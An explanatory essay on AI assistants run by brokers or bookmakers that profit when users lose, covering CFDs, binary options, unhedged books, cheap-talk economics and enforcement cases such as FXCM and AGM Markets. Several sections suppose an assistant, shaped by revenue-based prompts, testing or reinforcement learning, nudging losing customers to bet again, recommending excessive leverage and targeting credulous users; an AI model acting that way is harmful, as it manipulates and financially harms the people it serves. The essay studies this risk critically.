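# AI assistants run by firms that profit when their users lose

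## How a firm can earn money from its customers' losses

A conflict of interest exists when an adviser gains from a choice that is worse for the person advised. Mild conflicts are common. For example, a shop assistant on commission would rather sell the more expensive coat. In a few trades the conflict is more serious, because the firm earns more when the customer loses money. The best-documented case is online brokers that sell contracts for difference and binary options to the public, because courts and regulators in several countries have examined these firms' accounts. The same conflict can now arise with an AI assistant, a conversational program built on a language model that answers users' questions, recommends products or places orders for them. The firm that deploys the assistant is the operator, whether or not it built the underlying model. An operator that is also a broker or a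 bookmaker may gain from advice that costs the user money.

### Contracts for difference and leverage

In a contract for difference (CFD), one side pays the other the change in an asset's price between when the customer opens the contract and when they close it. The customer never owns the asset. Someone who expects a share index to rise takes a "long" position, and someone who expects it to fall takes a "short" one. The legal definition, in a notice from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's securities regulator, depends on what the contract does, whatever the seller calls it (ESMA, 2018). *ESMA reminds firms of CFD product intervention obligations* (Huertas, 2026) reports that the regulator expects many leveraged products sold as "perpetual futures" on Bitcoin and other crypto-assets to fall under the CFD rules.

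Most CFDs come with leverage, the ratio of the position a customer controls to the money the customer puts up, called the initial margin. At 500:1 the margin is 0.2% of the position, so an adverse price move of 0.2% erases it. At 30:1, the most that EU rules have allowed retail customers since 2018, it takes a move of about 3.3%. Ratios of 200:1 to 500:1 were common in Australia when the country's regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), wrote *Product intervention* (2019). The paper cites a British calculation that if a customer with a 500:1 position in pounds and dollars adds no money, the broker will have closed the trade at a loss within two hours 81% of the time. In 44% of cases the customer loses the whole margin or more.

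In a margin close-out, the broker automatically closes a customer's position once the customer's funds fall to a set fraction of the initial margin. ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) set that fraction at 50%, after finding that some providers let funds fall to between 0 and 30%. If the customer has no spare cash in the account, a 50% rule closes a 30:1 position after the price moves roughly 1.7% against the customer, and a 500:1 position after 0.1%. Close-out limits the damage, but it also makes the loss final even if the price soon recovers, and it fails when the price jumps past the closing level. The customer can then owe the broker money, unless the contract includes negative balance protection, which caps the loss at the funds in the trading account.

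### Binary options

A binary option is simpler. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor warning *Binary Options Fraud* describes it as a contract whose payout depends entirely on a yes/no proposition, typically whether an asset's price will finish above or below a stated level. The holder gets a fixed sum or nothing. Some of the contracts ASIC looked at lasted 30 seconds.

In ASIC's example, a customer stakes $100 on an index rising over the next ten minutes. The customer gets back the stake plus $80 if the index rises, and loses the stake if it falls. Over ten minutes, the index is about equally likely to rise or fall, so the expected result is about 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −10, a loss of $10 on every $100 staked. To break even, the customer needs a win rate *p* at which 80*p* = 100(1 − *p*), which is 100/180, or 55.6%.

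The more often a customer makes this bet, the more likely they are to be behind overall. In a simulation that ASIC reproduces from its European counterpart, with even odds on each bet, that chance is about 75% after 20 bets and about 92% after 150, when the most likely result is a loss of $1,500. The payout terms alone cause these losses, as they do at a roulette table, so the seller doesn't need to cheat. The terms can also be harsher than in ASIC's case. The SEC gives the example of a $50 contract that returns 50% on a win. At even odds, the customer loses $12.50 on average, and they would have to be right two times in three to break even.

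### Who takes the other side

Brokers usually sell both products "over the counter", meaning that the customer contracts directly with the broker instead of trading through an exchange. The broker is then the counterparty, the party on the other side of the trade. It can hedge by making a matching trade with another firm, called a liquidity provider, and collect from that firm whatever it owes the customer. Alternatively, it can keep the trade on its own account, in what the industry calls the B-book, or unhedged book.

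In another of ASIC's examples, a customer puts A$10,000 into a long CFD on the main Australian share index at 200:1 leverage, giving them a A$2 million position. The broker charges A$10 in commission, A$1,000 for the spread (the gap between its buying and selling prices, here 0.05% of the full A$2 million) and A$274 for one night's financing. The next day the index falls 0.2%, and the customer loses A$4,000 on the position. Suppose the customer closes the trade at that point. The table shows the result for each party, before the broker's own hedging costs, and what the results would have been if the index had stayed flat or risen 0.2%.

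| Index | Customer | Broker that hedges | Broker with an unhedged book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 0.2% | −A$5,284 | +A$1,284 | +A$5,284 |
| Unchanged | −A$1,284 | +A$1,284 | +A$1,284 |
| Rises 0.2% | +A$2,716 | +A$1,284 | −A$2,716 |

The hedged broker earns the same in every row, so it has no reason to hope the customer is wrong. It does have good reason to want large and frequent trades, because it charges on the whole position rather than on the margin. With the market flat, the charges here take almost 13% of the customer's money in a day. The unhedged broker makes four times as much when the index falls as when it stands still, and it loses money if the customer is right.

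ESMA's *Questions and Answers Relating to the provision of CFDs* (2016) distinguished between firms that hedge all client orders, none, or only some, such as those above a size limit or from certain clients. ESMA wrote that the conflict at firms that hedge none "in all likelihood cannot be managed" and that firms should avoid this business model. The guidance also described conflicts that can remain when a broker hedges. If the broker hedges with a sister company, the conflict stays inside the group. A broker can also keep the gains from favourable price movements between order and hedge while passing unfavourable ones on to the client.

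ESMA then applied the same reasoning to binary options. *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018), which renewed the temporary ban, exempted options that ran for at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus and left the provider fully hedged, earning nothing beyond charges disclosed in advance. A provider paid this way has no incentive to misreport prices or speculate against its client. An option had to meet all three conditions, so hedging alone was not enough, but the exemption shows that the yes/no payout was only part of the problem.

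A broker can treat customers differently when deciding whether to keep a trade or pass it on. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (2023) models this choice mathematically. An order is "toxic" if the price is about to move against whoever takes the other side. The broker estimates the probability of this for each order as it arrives and keeps the order if the estimate is below a cutoff, which depends on how much of the asset the broker already holds. *A Simple Strategy to Deal with Toxic Flow* (2025) derives a related rule for a broker facing both informed and uninformed traders, and gives an algorithm that learns the rule directly from data. Both papers present these rules as risk management, which they are, but a broker following one also tends to keep the orders of customers it expects to be wrong.

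It is hard to say how much brokers earn from their customers' losses. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, says in *Our Contracts for Difference (CFD) strategy* (2024) that the UK firms it supervises in this field mostly trade as principal, meaning that they are the counterparty to their clients. But a counterparty may be fully hedged, in which case it doesn't gain when its clients lose. In its *Preliminary Unaudited Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026), the London-listed broker Plus500 reported $739.4 million from spreads, overnight charges and commissions. It made a net loss of $9.8 million on customers' trading positions that year, after a net gain of $44.0 million the year before, which was about 6% of that year's trading income. The company expects these gains and losses to stay "broadly neutral over time". The first half of 2026 was similar, with trading income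 $19 million below the income from customer charges, according to AJ Bell's *Plus500 backs guidance as posts record sales after "outstanding" half* (2026).

Other sources give less detail. CMC Markets' *Our business model* combines gains and losses on client positions and hedges with spreads, commissions and financing in a single total of £289.7 million. ASIC attributed most of the A$2 billion that Australian issuers took in during 2018 to client losses and charges combined, without dividing the two. A yearly net figure near zero can also hide large gains from some customers and large losses to others, so it is little help in working out what the firm stood to gain from a particular customer at a particular time.

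### Four ways an operator may be paid

The brokers' accounts suggest sorting AI assistants by how their operators earn money. An operator may charge a flat fee, such as a monthly subscription, or it may charge for each transaction or hour of use. It may take a commission from a third party, usually a seller, when the user buys something. Or it may have revenue from user losses, meaning income that rises because the user loses money or becomes worse off in some other way.

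An operator profits directly from a user's losses if it would earn more when the user did worse, with the number of trades and hours of chat unchanged. This is true of an unhedged broker but not of a broker that earns its money from spreads.

Where a trading assistant falls on the scale therefore depends on how its broker hedges. If the broker does not hedge, it profits when customers lose, and the assistant meets the strict definition. A fully hedged broker instead earns a fee on each transaction. If the broker hedges selectively, the assistant's position can vary from one customer to the next, and neither the customer nor, probably, the assistant would know whether the broker profits from a loss on a given trade.

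A sportsbook's betting assistant fits the definition more closely. A bookmaker offering fixed odds keeps the losing stakes and pays the winners, so its betting revenue equals its customers' total net losses. This is true even if it balances its bets so carefully that it does not care which team wins. A bet looks the same on a betting exchange, but the exchange is a different business because it matches customers with one another and takes a commission.

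A shopping chatbot with sponsors falls outside the strict definition, because the operator earns the same commission whether or not the shopper likes the vacuum cleaner they bought, unless it is refunded. The operator still has a conflict of interest, since the chatbot's recommendation may follow the commission instead of the shopper's needs, but the operator earns nothing from the shopper's disappointment. A commission set as a percentage of the price comes closer to meeting the definition, because the operator then earns part of any overpayment.

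An AI companion, a chatbot designed for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, usually runs on a subscription, and a flat fee is the least objectionable of the four arrangements. But if a user grows lonelier through using the companion and keeps renewing for that reason, the operator earns more because the user is worse off, which fits the broad wording of the definition. Determining whether this happens requires evidence about users, since the payment plan alone cannot show it. Without that evidence, a subscription companion is only a related case.

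Fees per transaction fall outside the strict definition, but they still deserve suspicion when customers lose money on the average transaction, because a payment that rises with volume then also rises with losses. If a customer can expect to lose $10 on each $100 binary option, someone paid for each option the customer buys is in effect paid for each $10 of expected loss. ASIC counted more than 60,000 outside promoters who referred customers to Australian brokers, and 92% of the referral arrangements paid according to clients' trading volume. ESMA said that the pay of brokers' own sales staff should not depend on the volume or value of client trades unless the firm could show that it had the resulting conflict of interest under control.

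A firm that earns its money from trading volume has a reason to keep its customers solvent, because a customer who has lost everything stops trading. An unhedged broker has some of the same incentive, since it can profit from a customer's future losses only if the customer keeps trading. But it has already collected the customer's money by the time the customer leaves, and ESMA observed that retail accounts in these products tend to be short-lived, which puts firms under pressure to keep finding new clients.

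### How an operator shapes an assistant

The operator's financial interest affects the user only if it changes how the assistant behaves. The operator can influence that behaviour most directly through the system prompt, a text it places before every conversation, which users normally do not see. It might use the prompt to instruct a trading assistant to present leveraged products first, or to mention withdrawals only if the customer asks.

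The operator, or a developer working for it, can also fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples or ratings. This changes the model's internal parameters, so the resulting habits persist with no instruction in the prompt. An assistant trained on transcripts of a brokerage's most successful sales calls would pick up the salespeople's manner, including whatever they did to keep doubtful customers from hanging up.

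An operator's choice of what to optimize can also lead its assistant to increase customers' losses. Firms commonly run two versions of a feature side by side and keep the one with the better score. Suppose a seller of the binary options described above tests two versions of its assistant. Customers using the first place five $100 bets a month, and customers using the second place twenty. At an expected loss of $10 per bet, the firm earns $50 a month per customer from the first version and $200 from the second. If the score is revenue per user, the firm keeps the second version, which scores higher because its users lose more. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it or writing it down, if the score leaves out customers' results.

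An assistant's behavior also depends on the data it receives. With access to a customer's deposits, open positions and recent losses, it can warn the customer about a bad run, or suggest depositing more when the customer is most anxious to win the money back. Without access to the customer's cumulative losses, it cannot mention them, even if its other instructions are honest.

An operator that rents its model from a developer controls the prompt, the data and usually the measure of success, but only part of the training. The developer's training may make the model refuse some instructions, but how reliably it does so needs to be tested.

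### What changes when the salesperson is a program

Brokers employed sales staff with conflicts of interest long before they had chatbots, but most retail customers of these products had no adviser. ESMA and ASIC describe a business that recruits customers through online advertising and sells through a website, with professional advice uncommon. For many customers, an AI assistant would replace a web page and add something like personal advice to a sale that previously included none.

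An AI assistant could advise far more customers than a sales staff can. Plus500 had 242,440 active customers in 2025, who made about 69 million trades. No staff could have commented on each trade as the customer placed it, but software could. It could also use the customer's whole trading record, while a telephone salesman has only a few lines on a screen and whatever the customer reveals.

In a human sales team, some people push hard, others have scruples, and a few resign and talk to a journalist. An assistant applies the same instructions and trained habits to every customer, although its replies vary with the user and from one run to the next. A harmful instruction therefore reaches every customer at once, and a correction can reach them just as fast. The assistant has no sales bonus for a regulator to inspect. The nearest equivalent is the measure the operator uses to choose between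 versions of the assistant.

The program compares best with a human salesman in the records it can leave. An operator can store every conversation together with the prompt and model version that produced it. An investigator with access to the system can also send the same requests to two versions that differ only in the operator's incentive or instructions, and compare the answers. Nobody can rerun a salesman's phone call without his commission to see what he would have said. But the operator controls the logs and old versions, so an outsider can use them only if the operator has kept them and is willing or obliged to hand them over.

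## What economic theory predicts about advice from a party that gains when you lose

An assistant run by an unhedged broker can cost its users money through its advice only if they act on it. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when acting on advice makes sense, using models in which the adviser knows more than the listener and may have reasons to mislead.

### Advice that costs nothing to give

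The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser has private information and sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. The adviser faces no penalty for lying, the listener cannot check the message, and both know how far their interests differ. Economists call this "cheap talk".

Suppose the right share of a customer's savings to put into a fund is *x*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Only the adviser knows *x*. The customer wants to invest *x*, while the adviser wants the customer to invest *x* + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the share actually invested and the share they wanted.

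If the adviser's bias is 0.12 and the customer believes every figure, the adviser will add 0.12 to the truth. A customer who knows this would subtract 0.12, so the adviser would add 0.24, and so on. The customer therefore can't believe any exact figure, but may be able to believe a vague statement. Suppose the adviser says only "low", for *x* below 0.26, or "high". A customer who hears "low" invests 0.13, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" invests 0.63. An adviser who knows that *x* is 0.20 would like the customer to invest 0.32. The adviser can no longer exaggerate slightly, and 0.32 is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it is better to say "low", which is true. The cutoff is 0.26 because an adviser who knows that *x* is 0.26 wants the customer to invest 0.38, halfway between 0.13 and 0.63.

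The larger the bias, the fewer ranges the adviser can credibly distinguish, because each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b* and together they must fill the scale from 0 to 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum number of ranges as −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up. The table also shows the customer's typical error (the root-mean-square distance from *x*) when the adviser uses as many ranges as possible.

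| Adviser's bias *b* | Most ranges | Customer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the adviser conveys nothing, so the customer does as well as with no adviser. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof.

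Even in the other rows, the customer's investment is right on average. The bias makes the advice vaguer without pushing the customer's decisions upward. It also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is the customer's plus *b*². Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) point out in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* that a financial firm facing only customers like these would want to remove its own conflict of interest, for example by splitting its research arm from its investment bank.

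### When interests are exactly opposed

If every dollar the customer gains is a dollar the adviser loses, advice is worthless to a rational listener. Crawford (1998) explains why in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*. If the listener could gain by responding to a message, the adviser would lose by it and so would not send the message. That leaves a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the message carries no information and the listener ignores it. Wolitzky (2024) adds in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, that the result requires gains and losses to cancel out. It can fail if the two parties merely rank the outcomes in opposite order.

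When a broker takes the other side of a customer's trade and doesn't hedge it, the situation comes close to this case, because the broker gains whatever the customer loses, including charges. A rational customer would ignore the broker's tips. Knowing that the average trade loses money, they would probably not trade at all, unless they enjoyed it or wanted to offset a risk elsewhere.

Commission leaves more room for useful advice. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller earns the same amount from selling either of two goods. The seller can credibly tell the buyer which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A shopping assistant that earns the same commission on every vacuum cleaner could be useful in the same way. But Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because even a slight preference for selling one good might determine what the seller says.

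### Customers who misjudge the adviser or themselves

A broker's assistant can therefore do lasting harm only if some customers misjudge either its incentive or their own skill. Kartik and colleagues model the first mistake by adding credulous listeners, who take the adviser's words literally. This leads the adviser to exaggerate, and only the sophisticated listeners know by how much and correct for it.

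In their version with many listeners, the adviser exaggerates just enough to bring the average response to the level the adviser wants. Suppose a broker wants its customers to stake $12 more, on average, than is good for them. If half are credulous, the broker overstates the right stake by $24, and the credulous half overbet by that amount while the rest are unaffected. If only one customer in ten is credulous, the broker has to overstate it by $120. Educating most customers can therefore make the advice worse for those who remain credulous. The result assumes that the adviser can recommend any amount, however large, and that everyone receives the same message. An AI assistant that could recognise the credulous customers could give the others different advice.

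A customer can make the second mistake, overestimating their chance of winning, without any false belief about the broker. In ASIC's $100 binary option, someone who thinks they will win 60% of the time, just above the break-even rate, expects to gain an average of $8 per bet. If they actually win half the time, they lose an average of $10. They may know that the broker is betting against them and think the broker is mistaken. The broker can profit from this customer if its assistant doesn't correct them.

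*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how readily people discount an AI adviser's advice. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donated no differently.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 1,500 people on economic choices such as dividing a portfolio. Their chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Their explanation, which resembles the cheap-talk model, is that users expect some flattery, discount it and keep the information. A slant does harm when users don't expect it or underestimate it.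 This is mildly reassuring, but the chatbot had no stake in the decisions, and many users may find flattery easier to spot than a tilt toward a product that pays the operator.

### Why competition may not protect them

Inderst and Ottaviani's *Financial Advice* (2012) models customers who wrongly assume that their adviser is neutral. The adviser earns a commission *f* if the customer buys a product and nothing otherwise, but suffers a penalty *k*, such as a legal claim or a bad conscience, if the recommended product turns out to be unsuitable. A neutral adviser would recommend the product whenever it was at least 50% likely to suit the customer. The commissioned adviser recommends it whenever that probability exceeds ½ − *f*/(2*k*). With a commission of $100 and a penalty of $250, the threshold falls to 30%. If the penalty is only $100, the threshold falls to zero and the adviser recommends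 the product to everyone.

Wary customers anticipate this and will pay less for a product that comes with a large commission, which limits the seller's gain from offering one. Naive customers still believe in the 50% threshold, so the seller can raise the price and put some of the money into a larger commission, which makes the advice worse. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about six thousand recent buyers of investment products in Europe, more than half of whom thought that financial advisers or the product provider's own staff gave completely independent advice or information.

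In this model, the adviser and the seller together earn the most from naive customers when the advice is free. These customers see that there is no fee but underestimate how often the adviser will tell them to buy, so an honest rival who charged a fee would look like a worse deal. A free assistant inside a trading app appeals to customers for the same reason.

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why honest rivals may not warn customers about hidden charges. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Hilton charges $80 and recovers the other $20 from parking, telephone calls and other extras that guests didn't think about when booking. A competitor could charge $100 with no hidden extras and advertise Hilton's hidden charges. But a guest who learns about the extras can avoid them with $10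 worth of inconvenience, which brings the total cost of a night at the Hilton to $90. That is still less than the competitor's $100, so these guests stay at the Hilton and the competitor gains nothing from its advertisement. In this example, the hidden charges survive as long as more than half of guests remain unaware of them.

If an honest broker teaches a customer that the average trade loses money, the customer may stop trading altogether, and the broker then gains nothing. Gabaix and Laibson describe something similar in mutual funds, where an investor who learns that stock picking doesn't work moves to a cheap index fund. A firm outside the trade that runs a general-purpose assistant on a flat subscription loses nothing by telling a user not to buy binary options. A second opinion from such an assistant is cheap, but a customer who trusts the broker's assistant has little reason to ask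 for one.

Investigators might also detect deception by using market data to compare products' commissions with their value to customers. *Deception under Competitive Intermediation* models intermediaries who choose between promoting a transparent product and one with a hidden drawback. In this model, when customers are being deceived, products that pay higher commissions are worth less to them.

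### An assistant that weighs revenue against welfare

Suppose an assistant maximizes *w* times the operator's revenue plus (1 − *w*) times the user's welfare, and the operator keeps a share *s* of each dollar the user loses. One more dollar of loss changes the assistant's score by *ws* − (1 − *w*), so the assistant favours the loss when *w* exceeds 1/(1 + *s*). For an operator that keeps everything (*s* = 1), the threshold is 0.5. At *s* = 0.7, the profit share in the case of the currency broker FXCM, it is about 0.59. At *s* = 0.1 it is about 0.91, so an operator with a small share of the losses has to weight revenue very heavily for the assistant to favour them.

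The threshold falls if the operator measures welfare badly. Suppose it relies on satisfaction ratings that reflect only half of each dollar lost, perhaps because customers blame the market. The condition becomes *w* > 0.5/(0.5 + *s*), and at *s* = 0.7 a weight of 0.42 is enough. If the operator doesn't measure welfare at all, *w* is effectively 1 and any positive share meets the condition.

A fee per trade gives the assistant a different incentive. Suppose *w* is 0.6, the fee is $10, and the assistant can recommend one of three trades. Before the fee, the user's expected results from these trades are a gain of $40, zero and a loss of $40. The table shows the assistant's score for recommending each one. Not trading scores zero.

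| Expected result before the fee | Hedged broker | Unhedged broker |
|---|---|---|
| +$40 | +18 | −6 |
| $0 | +2 | +2 |
| −$40 | −14 | +10 |

For the even trade, the hedged broker earns $10 and the user loses $10, so the score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The hedged broker's assistant ranks good trades highest, but it will also recommend an unlimited number of pointless ones, each costing the user $10. With *w* = 1, it would recommend all three trades equally, since the fee is the same however they turn out. The unhedged broker's assistant ranks the trades in the opposite order and steers the user away from the good one.

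An assistant can rarely predict which way a currency will move in the next ten minutes, so it has little chance of picking individual trades that will lose. It can predict the effects of leverage, frequent trading and poor payout terms much better, so a revenue-seeking assistant would do most of its damage through them.

### How harmful advice can arise without instructions

Training can increase customers' losses without anyone planning it, just as a test that keeps the higher-earning version of an assistant can. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the model produces different replies and a score determines which kinds become more frequent. Suppose an assistant sometimes suggests a break to a customer who has just lost money, and sometimes suggests another bet. If one customer in ten takes the bet, staking $100 with an expected loss of $10, suggesting it earns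 the operator $1 on average. Suggesting a break earns nothing, so a score based on revenue favours suggesting the bet.

The nine customers who ignore the suggestion hardly affect the result. Training therefore adapts the assistant to the customers who respond, many of whom probably misjudge the assistant or their own chances. If the assistant also has access to customers' trading records, it may learn to make the suggestion mainly to those who respond.

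There is little direct evidence for this process. The closest is work by Condorelli and others, cited by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, in which advisers trained by reinforcement learning conveyed less information as their bias grew. But when Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested ready-made language models, the models revealed far more than the theory predicts. Optimizing a model for revenue may therefore matter more than merely giving it a conflicting interest.

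### Does reputation solve the problem?

In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), an adviser with uncertain motives earns trust by giving accurate information over time, and this can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. The theory gives some support to a broker who argues that it depends on repeat business and would be foolish to ruin its customers. But Sobel also describes situations in which the adviser gains by exploiting that trust.

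The defence depends on how much more harmful advice earns, how likely customers are to detect it, and how long they would otherwise stay. Suppose harmful advice earns the operator more each month than honest advice, but each month the customer has a probability *d* of finding out and leaving. Harmful advice pays overall if it earns more than 1 + *dT* times as much a month as honest advice, where *T* is the average number of further months an honestly advised customer would stay.

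If customers would stay another 19 months and have a 20% chance of noticing harmful advice each month, that advice must earn the firm 4.8 times as much as honest advice to be worth giving, so honesty is probably more profitable. If they would stay only one more month, harmful advice needs to earn just 20% more. If they would stay 19 months but have only a 2% chance of noticing each month, it needs to earn 38% more. Reputation therefore discourages harmful advice when customers come back and can see how the advice turned out. For example, a customer may discover within a week that a shopping assistant recommended a bad vacuum cleaner.

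The defence is much weaker in trading. Retail accounts are short-lived, so *T* is small, and harmful advice reduces it further by emptying the account. Outcomes are also noisy. If an assistant's tips win 48% of the time when a coin toss would win 50%, a customer needs about 2,500 bets before the gap reaches two standard errors. Most will have run out of money or interest long before then. Benabou and Laroque (1992) reach a similar conclusion about market insiders and financial gurus in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*. Because even honest forecasts are often wrong, a dishonest forecaster can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

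Customers as a group may not learn to avoid hidden charges. Gabaix and Laibson expect people to learn to avoid a particular charge over time, but new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives the defence some support. When they made their chatbot more sycophantic, users found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. But users answered right after each decision, so they were reacting to the conversation itself. A polite, well-informed assistant that recommends too much leverage might score very well on the same questions.

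A long relationship can also make betrayal more profitable. A customer who has had months of sound advice on small trades may trust the assistant with a large deposit. If the operator can earn more from that deposit than from all the customer's likely future business, its reputation with that customer no longer gives it a reason to be honest.

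## What courts and regulators found inside the brokers

Court cases are some of the best evidence on whether brokers with this conflict of interest mislead their customers, because investigators can demand contracts, invoices and recordings of phone calls. Four cases, two from the United States and two from Australia, show the conflict in different forms. FXCM, a currency broker, hid its stake in a firm that traded against FXCM's customers. In the other three cases, salespeople talked customers into depositing and trading more, and the businesses behind them profited when those customers lost.

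### FXCM's hidden market maker

Until about 2007, FXCM, a New York broker, traded with its retail customers mainly through a dealing desk, a division that set their prices and took the other side of their trades. It then moved most of them to its "No Dealing Desk" service. Banks and other market makers (firms that continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell) would compete for each order. FXCM would add a markup to the best price and make matching trades with the customer and the market maker, so it would earn the same whether the customer won or lost. FXCM promised on its website that there was "No conflict of interest between broker and trader".

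The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), found that this was false. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Forex Capital Markets, LLC* (2017), traces the conflict to an employment contract. In 2009, FXCM's managers planned a computer program that would compete with banks to quote prices to FXCM's customers, and they hired a high-frequency trader to build it. His contract gave him a salary and 30% of the program's trading profits, and FXCM kept the other 70%.

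In early 2010, FXCM's compliance department warned that trading against customers might contradict the firm's marketing. FXCM kept both the plan and the marketing. The trader set up his own company, resigned in April, and ran the same program as a supposedly outside market maker.

The 70/30 split continued under a services agreement, which required the new company to pay FXCM $21 for every $1 million it traded. Both sides believed this was about 70% of the profits, so they must have expected the company to make around $30 per million. When profits fell well below that, they cut the payment to $16 per million, starting in September 2011. A genuine volume fee would not have needed to fall with profits. FXCM's invoices also described the amounts due as "P&L" (profit and loss), and FXCM prepared its own monthly profit statement by subtracting the trader's 30% from the company's trading result.

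FXCM gave one market maker a $2 million interest-free loan and free office space for about a year. It also favoured this market maker when routing orders. The market maker won every tie and could see rivals' quotes in real time, and FXCM added a smaller markup to its prices, which made them more competitive. For a time, the market maker could also hold an order briefly and fill it at the price from the start or the end of the delay, whichever suited it better. It was the only market maker that paid FXCM for orders.

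Between 2010 and 2014, the company paid FXCM about $77 million. If that was 70% of its profits, its total profits were about $110 million. In a press release, the CFTC (2017) called the 70% a share of revenue, but the contract and statements described in the order concern profits.

At $30 per million, the company made only 30 cents on a $10,000 position, and a bank filling the same order might have made about as much. Customers could hardly have discovered the arrangement from their own results. The CFTC did not estimate how much the arrangement cost them.

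FXCM's staff hid the company's name. When it appeared on an internal list of the largest market makers, one employee asked whether to black it out, and another replied, "Good catch, put them as HFT 1". A 2011 chart for customers listed seven banks by name but put the company, by far the largest market maker, under "All Others". In late 2012, an anonymous user of an online forum described the arrangement fairly accurately. FXCM replied that it did not own the company and implied that confidentiality agreements had kept it from naming its market makers, although it had no such agreement with this one.

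FXCM also gave false answers to the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body. In October 2013, a compliance officer wrote that FXCM had no direct or indirect interest in any firm supplying prices to its retail clients. Two days later, FXCM's chief executive, Drew Niv, told the association's staff that he knew the trader from the trader's time at other market makers. The following April, a compliance officer described the trader, who had been a managing director, as a former "consultant" who had mainly written software.

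FXCM, its parent company, Niv and his co-founder William Ahdout had to pay a $7 million penalty between them, less than a tenth of what the market maker had paid FXCM. The broker and the two founders also agreed to give up their US registrations permanently. FXCM had more than 20,000 active retail accounts the summer before, so losing the registrations was probably the heavier sanction. They settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

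### Yukom and the binary options salespeople

Yukom Communications, an Israeli company, sold binary options to investors in the United States and elsewhere through two websites, BinaryBook and BigOption. Its salespeople said they represented the investors' interests, but the websites' owners made money when investors lost.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Israeli Company Sentenced to 22 Years in Prison* (2019) summarises the trial evidence against Yukom's chief executive, Lee Elbaz. Staff under her supervision gave investors false names and qualifications and claimed to be calling from London. They misrepresented the likely returns, the suitability of the product, and whether and how investors could withdraw their money. They also misdescribed the terms of the "bonuses", "risk free trades" and "insured trades" they offered, and used them in ways that harmed investors.

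Five people who had worked for Elbaz pleaded guilty, and four of them testified against her. In August 2019 a jury convicted her of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud, and that December a judge sentenced her to 22 years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Israeli Company Found Guilty* (2019) valued the options at about $145 million, while the later sentencing release says investors bought more than $100 million of them. Neither figure measures investors' net losses, because some binary options pay out.

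Of the four cases, this one has the firmest finding that a person running such a business lied, because a criminal jury must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. But the published summary comes from the prosecutors and contains much less about contracts and pay than the Australian judgments do.

### AGM Markets and "kill your customers"

AGM Markets held an Australian licence to deal in derivatives. Two other firms, OT Markets and Ozifin Tech, sold CFDs under that licence as AGM's authorised representatives. The licence covered general advice only, so none of the three could lawfully give customers advice based on their personal circumstances. They operated from late 2017 to mid-2018.

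In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v AGM Markets Pty Ltd (in liquidation)* (2020), Justice Beach worked out from the firms' contracts who received the customers' money. AGM was entitled to between 5% and 7% of each month's "Client P&L", and its representatives to the rest. The contracts didn't define the term, but he read it as the deposited money that clients had lost through trading, minus their profits on other trades. If a representative's clients lost A$100,000 in a month, the representative received at least A$93,000. AGM also had customers of its own, and it appears to have hedged some of their trades and kept others on its own account.

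The firms charged no commission, so their trading income came from client losses on unhedged trades or the spread on hedged ones. Yet their account managers often told clients that the firm made money only if the client did.

The account managers worked by telephone from Israel, Cyprus and the Philippines. A typical customer had clicked on an online advertisement, which at OT was often about Bitcoin. At AGM and OT, account managers asked customers to install screen-sharing software and then log in to their online bank accounts. Bryan Cecilio, a former account manager for OT's clients, testified that the purpose was to see how much money clients had and encourage them to deposit it. The contractor he worked for paid cash incentives for deposits and trained staff to get clients to open many positions at once, which made losses more likely. Account managers for OT had instructions to "kill your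 customers", according to ASIC's *Federal Court imposes $75 million penalty on OTC derivative issuer AGM Markets* (2020). Justice Beach took this to mean encouraging clients to deposit and trade until they lost their funds.

ASIC's evidence covered 41 clients of the three firms. It included at least 677 statements telling a client to open, close or keep a particular position, 276 urging a deposit, and 224 recommending a trading strategy. One account manager told a worried client that her loss was a normal fluctuation and that, in her place, they would add more money. Another advised a client to trade in much larger volumes when the client's small trades were failing.

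Account managers presented extra deposits as a way to reduce risk, but Justice Beach explained that they increase it. Suppose a customer has $1,000 in their account and a position that will lose all of it if the market falls 2%. With another $1,000, the position can stay open through a fall of almost 4%, but if the market falls 4%, the customer loses $2,000.

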